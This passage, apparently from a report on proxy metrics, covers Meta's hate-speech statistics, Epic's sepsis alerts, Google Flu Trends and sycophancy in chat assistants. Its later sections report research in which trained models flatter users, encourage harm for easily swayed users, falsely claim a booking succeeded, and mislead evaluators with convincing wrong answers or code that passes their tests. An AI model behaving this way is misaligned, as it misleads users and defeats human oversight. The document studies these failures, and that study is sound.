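| Software finds more | 100,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 80% | 30% |
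| Reporting becomes harder | 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 5% |
| Reporting becomes harder and hateful posts double | 200,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 2.5% |

The last three situations have the same proactive rate, but the share of hateful posts that the company removes is 12 times as large in the first of the three as in the last. If everyone in a private group agrees with a hateful post, it may never be reported. If the software misses it too, it doesn't lower the rate.

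Meta acknowledges most of this. It explains that the rate may fall if user reporting improves, and that the rate leaves out violations the company failed to detect. The rate can also rise because of an easy target, such as a spammer who posts the same recognisable link 10 million times.

According to Kantor's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017, when the company began reporting the figure, to about 95% by late 2020. By October 2021 it was over 97%. Some of this rise was real progress, since Facebook relied mainly on user reports in 2016 and later built software to find hate speech.

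That October, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents, and Fox Business ran the opening of the article as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. In 2019, Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the Journal, this inflated the software's apparent success in the company's public statistics.

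According to the documents, a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts accounting for just 2% of the views of hate speech that broke the rules, and in March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5%. The engineer had thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy.

The 97% and the 3% to 5% can both be true because they are shares of different totals. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful items that would all get the same number of views. Software removes 400 of them, and user reports lead to the removal of another 12. The proactive rate is 400 out of 412, or 97%, but the software has removed only 4% of the hate speech.

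The real figures are harder to compare directly because the proactive rate counts posts, while the internal estimates count views. The rate can also include posts that software found and a person then reviewed, whereas the internal estimates were for automated removals. A share of views also gives little weight to posts that Facebook deleted before many people saw them, unless staff estimated how many views the deletions prevented. These differences could explain part of the gap, but the engineer doubted that Facebook would ever have a model that caught "even a majority of integrity harms".

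### Facebook's reply

Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that critics were using the wrong measure. He agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that prevalence matters most. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of views, down by almost half in three quarters. The first published figure, from Kantor, was 0.10% to 0.11% for the third quarter of 2020.

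Prevalence is the better measure because it includes posts that the software missed. It can also fall without more removals, because Facebook can show a post to fewer people when its software rates the post as likely to be hateful, but not likely enough to delete.

Removals alone probably explain little of the decline. If automated removals prevented 4% of hate-speech views, prevalence without them would have been 0.052% instead of 0.050%. Most of the fall would then have to come from something else, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people, recommending fewer hateful groups, or a change in what people posted. Rosen credited AI systems with a significant portion of the fall. A holdout could confirm this, but the published trend can't because it doesn't separate the software's effect from changes in users' behaviour.

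Outsiders couldn't draw their own random sample of views or relabel Facebook's. They also couldn't tell from one global figure whether hate speech was much more common in a particular language or country. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook's metrics and concluded in 2022 that the company had calculated them fairly. The audit makes arithmetic errors or invented figures less likely, but people can still disagree with Facebook's definition of hate speech.

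The proactive rate failed because it left out missed posts, and discouraging complaints made this problem worse. Estimating the software's share of all hate-speech views requires an estimate of the total, which people can produce by labeling a random sample. Facebook's staff had such an estimate within about a year and a half of the first published rate, but the public did not learn of it until nearly four years after that rate was published.

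### Meta's figures since 2025

In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content and largely stopped using software to look for less severe violations, relying on user reports instead. Facebook's removals then fell sharply.

| Period | Hateful items Facebook acted on |
|---|---|
| July to September 2020 | 22.1 million |
| October to December 2024 | 5.8 million |
| January to March 2025 | 3.4 million |
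| July to September 2025 | 1.2 million |

The 2020 figure comes from Culliford's *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views*, and the early 2025 figure from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). The other two figures came up at an Australian inquiry into antisemitism in July 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that the commissioner asked Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, for a plausible explanation of the 79% drop between those two figures. Good replied, "I truly don't know." He agreed that Meta might leave up content that nobody reports, but said the company was monitoring this very carefully.

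The proactive rate for hateful content fell too, as Social Media Today pointed out. Once Meta set its software to look for less, the rate would have fallen whether or not people were seeing more harmful content. The decline therefore can't establish that they were, although Social Media Today interpreted this kind of decline that way and may be right.

Meta says the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. If so, there are at least two possible explanations. The millions of removals may have made little difference to what people saw, or reviewers may have counted fewer posts as violations because the rules were narrower. Labelling one sample under both sets of rules, as described earlier, would distinguish between these explanations.

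*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports on an outside study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which the count of hateful comments on Facebook rose from about 6,900 to 30,000 and the count of violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600. The group used an AI model with an accuracy of about 79% to label the comments, so many of the comments it counted as hateful may not have been. But if the group examined the same number of comments each time and the model's error rates stayed constant, false positives would have made the relative increase look smaller than it was.

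Meta questioned the study's conclusions. Both may be right, because a count of comments and a share of views measure different things, and the two sides may define hate differently.

User reports also matter more now that Meta depends on them. In October 2025, the European Commission criticised the company for using unnecessary steps and confusing designs in its process for reporting illegal content. *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026) says that Meta reduced the number of steps for users in the EU in November 2026. If more people now report posts successfully, the proactive rate in the EU should fall even if the software is as good as before.

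### A measurement that changed along with the system

Prevalence is also an imperfect metric, because estimates can change when reviewers label samples differently. Meta's estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave largely the same explanation for increases in several categories one quarter earlier.

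On Facebook, the figure then fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the drop to language models that the company used to close gaps in enforcement. But Meta had announced in March that it was also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this.

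The enforcement system and the labeller may therefore have changed at about the same time, and either change could have lowered measured prevalence. The relabelling check described earlier would separate the two effects. Meta's explanation is plausible, because its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, new AI systems caught over twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

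The same account cites an 80% fall in user reports of high-profile impersonation as a success. This is weaker evidence, since it again depends on how often users report.

Meta now also publishes its enforcement precision, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. But precision doesn't count missed violations, so a company could achieve 100% by removing ten blatant violations and ignoring a million others.

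### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

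A common measure of such a model is its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's fact sheet put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

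In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. Using only the model's scores from before the sepsis began, they found an AUC of just 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. The alerts were most likely to help patients with sepsis who triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly from their doctors, but only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) were in this group.

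Epic and the researchers disagreed about how to define sepsis as well as how well the model performed. Epic had used billing codes, while the researchers used clinical criteria that a computer could apply to test results and treatment records. Their senior author, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but called the billing definition "imprecise", according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point, but it doesn't reliably show when. An alert can therefore be counted as correct even if it arrives after doctors have begun treatment.

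This was a serious problem for Epic's model because its inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an order is good evidence that the patient's bill will later list sepsis. But it's useless as a warning to the doctor who placed it. This resembles the causal failure described earlier, because the input accompanies the outcome but gives doctors nothing new to act on.

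Later studies tested this directly. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2024) found an AUC of 0.62 when they used predictions from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two emergency departments, with a median warning of zero minutes.

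The model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The evidence points more to a proxy that was poor from the start than to one that drifted, though the age of the training data may have contributed. The validation appeared about three years after the model's release and 20 months after the last patient in the study. A hospital could have run a similar check on its own records within months.

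### Epic's second model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, addresses the earlier methodological concerns and can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the alert threshold separately at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

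| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before doctors' first relevant order | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Score needed for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 35 |

The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model also still performs well when the researchers count only scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test, so its scores don't just reflect doctors' suspicions. But the result can depend on which of these orders sets the cutoff. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, whichreports one model's AUC under a common definition of sepsis, the AUC didn't fall when researchers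 used only predictions from before cultures and antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only those from before the first lactate test.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before a count was available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave a useful warning for at most 42% of all cases there.

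The number of false alerts depends on what counts as one prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. They first judged each hospitalisation by its highest score, taken from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then evaluated predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

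The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse faces when an alert appears. It isn't typical of every hospital, since Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours. The Boston hospitals used a version that Epic had not tuned to their patients, and the two studies calculated their figures differently.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, because early false alarms suppressed useful later alerts. A model that passes its test can therefore fail because of how a hospital displays its output.

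A deeper problem is that the sepsis labels in these studies depend on what doctors do, which can make the model look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, and the patient's organ function worsens. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient meets the criteria and a false alarm counts as a correct prediction. If the model misses a patient whose sepsis nobody recognises or treats, the miss isn't counted.

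Two findings suggest that the first error was small. The rate of sepsis at the four health systems didn't change significantly after they switched models, although they had already been using alerts from the old one. In the Boston study, doctors couldn't see the scores, and the patient-level AUC was still 0.86. Neither finding addresses untreated sepsis. To find those cases, doctors would have to read the charts of a random sample of patients, including some whom the model never flagged.

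By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model. More than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends became a worse proxy even though nobody was trying to raise its numbers. Launched in 2008, it used people's searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected this data from doctors but published it about two weeks late, while Google's estimates were available almost immediately.

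Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept 45 terms. With so many candidates, some will match well by chance. The engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball, for example, because its season coincides with flu season. The proxy was therefore somewhat optimized to fit the CDC data before launch, but searchers had nothing to gain by changing the estimates afterwards.

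Google's flu estimates first failed in 2009, when swine flu arrived in spring, outside the usual season. They missed the first wave, an example of extremal failure, and Google revised the model that autumn. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that later estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were more than double the CDC's figure.

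Alarming news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Someone with a cold could then search for flu treatments because Google had suggested it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, partly because Google never published the full list of 45 terms.

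Weekly reports from doctors, which did not depend on Google, revealed the error. Even so, the long run of overestimates went on for about 18 months before it drew wide public attention in February 2013. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

The searches still contained useful information. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, while a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures was off by 0.31. Combining the two reduced the average error to 0.23, so Google could have kept much of the benefit of its faster data by regularly correcting it with the doctors' reports.

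## When human ratings themselves become the target

Doctors' reports exposed the errors in Google's flu estimates because the reports did not depend on Google. People's ratings of a chat assistant lose this independence when the developer trains the assistant to earn high ratings. The assistant can then earn a higher rating with a better answer, or with one that is only more pleasant or convincing. The best-documented result is *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

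### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated GPT-4o. OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers. It then has the model write answers to many prompts, scores them with several reward signals, and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

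Most of OpenAI's checks favoured the new version. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch, disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

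OpenAI chose to launch because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports of it supporting delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

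OpenAI admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, would now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said instead that it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

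### How sure OpenAI was of the cause

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it had launched, but it was less sure why the model had become sycophantic. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, even though each had looked beneficial by itself. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

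Changes that pass when tested separately could fail when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer, while rewards based on users' reactions add 1.5. If the user-based rewards have 20% of the total weight, flattery loses half a point overall. Raising their weight to 35% reduces that loss to an eighth of a point. A second increase of the same size brings the weight to 50%, and flattery gains a quarter of a point.

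This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't confirm it. The most direct test would be to retrain the same model without the thumbs signal, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test in its account. OpenAI also said in its first statement that it already used thumbs ratings in training, so the change was apparently to use them as an additional reward.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers from the account that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. Lambert blames ChatGPT's sycophancy on errors in training and evaluation, and disagrees with colleagues who suspected that OpenAI had caused it on purpose.

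### A launch test with the same blind spot

The A/B tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with users' choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. These launch tests therefore relied partly on the same kind of judgement that OpenAI had just trained the model to score well on.

Suppose 1,000 candid answers to personal questions receive 30 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, while 1,000 flattering answers receive 40 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. If 20% of a model's answers are flattering, 64% of its ratings are positive. If training on these ratings raises the share of flattering answers to 60%, the share of positive ratings rises to 72%. An A/B test would correctly show that users prefer the new model, and running it on a hundred times as many users would only make that result more precise.

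The expert testers instead compared the model's behaviour with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. They also had no personal stake in being told they were right. Their impressions were vague, but the training had not directly rewarded the model for pleasing them.

This is one case, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have felt that something was wrong with a model when nothing was. If that happens before most launches, giving testers a veto would block many good updates. But their unease was a good reason to read a sample of conversations before launching, and to have someone other than the users judge them. Operators need some human judgements that are never used in training so that they can make this kind of check.

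### Why approval can favour agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, optimisation increases agreement with that belief if agreeing answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly.

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another. Let p be the chance that the model agrees before training, and let w be how much more strongly training favours an agreeing answer than a correction. The chance of agreement after training is

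pw / (pw + 1 − p)

If p is 20%, agreement with the false belief rises to 33% when w is 2 and to 80% when w is 16. If the reward favours corrections instead, so that w is a quarter, agreement falls to 6%. If the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with, agreement stays rare. With p at 0.1% and w at 4, it rises only to 0.4%.

The researchers tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake or to answers that correct it. They added a user's wrong suggestion or objection to factual questions and generated 64 answers of each kind per question. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

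Preference data therefore doesn't always reward flattery, and on most of these prompts it rewarded the truth. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes a harsher view, arguing that asking people "which response is better?" inevitably mixes up quality and agreement, so no amount of such data can remove the bias. Its argument is theoretical, and the results of Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias depends heavily on the prompt.

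Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. Lambert quotes a similar remark by the AI researcher John Schulman, who calls the question "important and understudied". Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT always come from the person who wrote the prompt. The conjecture still needs a direct test, but if it is right, these ratings are a particularly risky kind of human judgement to train on.

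### Training on thumbs from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had simulated the possible effects of such training months before the GPT-4o update (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

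The model started out mostly harmless, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, it encouraged drug use or violence when the user wanted permission. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to react badly when the model admitted this, so the model learned to say it had booked the ticket.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

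Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model switched from lying about the ticket to talking users out of the trip.

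The users were simulated, and the researchers designed their feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real users reward such behaviour. If 2% of conversations involved gameable users, an audit of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations would include about 100 with such users. Reviewers reading those conversations could notice the harmful advice even though the average rating had improved. To catch the booking lie, they would also need to see the tool's error message, which was hidden from the user.

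### Evaluators who get worse at spotting errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks, using rewards that imitated human approval. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students to judge outputs from before and after this training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program, with bonuses for correct verdicts.

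| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

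The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators' judgments became less accurate than chance. The evaluators had not become lazier, since readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, using more believable invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, so the student evaluators relied more on running a few tests, which the models had learned to pass. One trained model's wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

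The experiment is the most direct evidence that training can make human review itself less reliable, though its models were small and are now old, and few people judge long passages in three minutes when the answer matters. An operator who saw only the approval figures would think all three models had improved. A gold set of older outputs might not reveal the problem either, because the evaluators might judge those as well as before.

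### What sycophantic answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and accounts of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is at fault in a dispute. When the members had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

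In one experiment from a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A developer who chose between the two models based on these users' ratings would pick the sycophantic one.

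Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached more reassuring conclusions in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

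Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial view than against it. Its advice still narrowed the gap between participants with opposite views by about a fifth, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed expected it to widen the gap. It also made participants more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on the gap, and participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

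The two studies' findings can be reconciled. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one that disagreed, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic model with an even more sycophantic one. People may like a fair amount of agreement but not too much. Cheng and colleagues also studied personal conflicts, where people probably welcome being told they are right more than they do in a forecasting task.

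In the second study, the extra sycophancy removed most of the chatbot's moderating effect, but user ratings fell only slightly. The usefulness rating dropped by 0.07 points, and the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again dropped by 1.5 percentage points. A small A/B test could easily miss differences of that size.

### Sycophancy in current assistants

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models. All of them gave more arguments for the user's view than against it, but this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Commercial pressure doesn't seem to have made models steadily more or less sycophantic by this measure.

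In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test. A language model plays a user who pushes for a particular answer over five messages, and another model judges the replies. The test scores sycophancy separately from coldness, which covers ignoring or distorting what the user has shared, or overriding their choices. With ordinary instructions, the eight models failed between 26% and 64% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. Of these failures, 94% came after the first reply, so rating a single answer would miss most of them.

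The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first and wrote a third set of instructions asking for both firmness and warmth. The table shows failure rates for two of the models.

| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
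| Firm but warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

An operator who measured only sycophancy would choose the second row and might not notice that the assistant had become dismissive. The third row looks like the best compromise, but the researchers tuned those instructions against their own scoring rules.

These rates don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues gave up some realism to have the simulated users keep pressure on the models, and where possible they kept versions of the scenarios that one of the tested models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed. The judging model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the researchers warn developers not to train on its scores, because a model could learn to satisfy the judging model's interpretation of the rules without becoming more honest.

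### Judgements that are harder to win

Some human judgements are more difficult to win by pleasing or misleading the judge, but they all cost more than a thumbs-up.

| Judgement | Why it resists better | How a system could still win it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters who did not write the prompt | They have less reason to favour the user's view | Sounding confident and thorough | Wages, and they know less about the user's situation |
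| Experts with enough time | They can check evidence and reasoning | Errors too subtle for them to find | Many hours of scarce labour |
| Outcomes checked later | Pleasant wording doesn't change whether a ticket exists | Passing a narrow check, like two easy tests | Delay, and many conversations have no clear outcome |
| Users asked after reflection | They may have seen the consequences | Leaving them with a lasting false belief | Fewer answers, and faded memories |

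Williams and colleagues give another reason to expect paid raters to be safer than users. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't single out the 2% who are easiest to influence. This protection disappears when raters judge their own conversations with the model. It also doesn't prevent the confident, well-argued errors that misled evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues.

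More time and better evidence seem to help people catch convincing errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness, its accuracy improved, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. True correctness meant the combined verdict of three to five people with no time limit for the reading task, and passing an average of 34 tests for programs. However, one of the rewards that went wrong came from a reward model trained to imitate people who also had no time limit, and optimising against it still produced more convincing errors. Careful judgements therefore protect much less against such errors when a model trained to imitate them replaces them.

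Developers use such models because human judgements take so long. At three minutes each, 4,000 judgements take 200 hours. At ten minutes they take 667 hours, and at the 25 minutes that dietitians and teachers needed per scenario in the study by Szymanski and colleagues, they take 1,667. That may be feasible for a quarterly audit, but training needs far more judgements, and continually.

Later outcomes are most useful for tasks with a verifiable result. An operator can check whether a booking exists or whether a program still works a month later. For advice about a quarrel with a friend, the operator can at best ask the user again after a week or two. OpenAI's plan to give weight to long-term satisfaction is a similar approach, but there is little evidence for it. The participants in the live-chat experiment left more convinced that they had been right, and someone who never apologises may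 be just as satisfied with the advice a month later. A delayed question should be better at catching visible failures, such as a failed booking or an impulsive resignation, than advice that leaves the user mistaken but satisfied.

### What user ratings are still good for

Ratings are still useful. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and Lambert finds it a clearer signal than a thumbs-up because people press it in frustration. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* also prefers negative signals to positive ones. But a thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong. In the simulated bookings, users disliked hearing about a real failure, and the model learned to hide it. An operator gets more from a thumbs-down by having someone read the conversation than by using the rating directly for training.

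Ignoring users leads to other mistakes. A reviewer can tell whether an answer is correct, but the user knows best whether it addressed their problem. The accuracy-first instructions show the risk of pursuing correctness alone. Lambert also suggests that the withdrawn version of GPT-4o may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI's published account doesn't rule this out, because it gives no results by type of conversation.

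User feedback also helped to end the episode. OpenAI monitored users' reactions and other signals over the weekend after the launch, and by Sunday it was convinced that something was wrong. Users who had spent a few days with the model and could describe their complaints in their own words gave the company information that it had not got from thumbs ratings in the A/B test.

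## Responding to divergence without spoiling the check

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days by restoring the previous version. Rolling back is usually the fastest response when a proxy metric diverges from its target, but it doesn't repair the metric, so the next version may have the same fault. Slower responses address more of the problem but require more resources.

### Six responses, from fastest to slowest

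| Response | When it suits | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | A recent release caused a serious fall | Every other improvement in the release | People have already adapted, or the next release repeats the fault |
| Cap or constrain the proxy | The proxy works at moderate scores but not at extreme ones | Some real gains, if the cap is too low | The limit rests on too few cases |
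| Add a guardrail that can block a launch | Many teams ship changes | More judgements and slower launches | Many small losses pass one at a time |
| Add a model of human judgements to the objective | The proxy leaves out something people can judge | The independence of those judgements | The system learns to please the model or the judges |
| Replace the proxy | The old one is poor at every score level | Months of testing and a break in the trend | The new proxy has gaps of its own |
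| Accept the loss openly | Every remedy costs more than the loss | A known loss on the target | Nobody revisits the decision |

Rolling back a release recovers only the losses it caused. In the twelve-week example, restoring the old ranker should recover about 3.5 of the 4 points lost, but if uploaders have started to pad their videos, those videos will remain. With a chat assistant, the operator also has to decide which model to train next. In simulations of repeated training, Wolf and colleagues found it safest to restart each round from the model as it was before any training on rewards, although this limited how far they could optimise. Continuing from a later model often failed to undo early overoptimisation.

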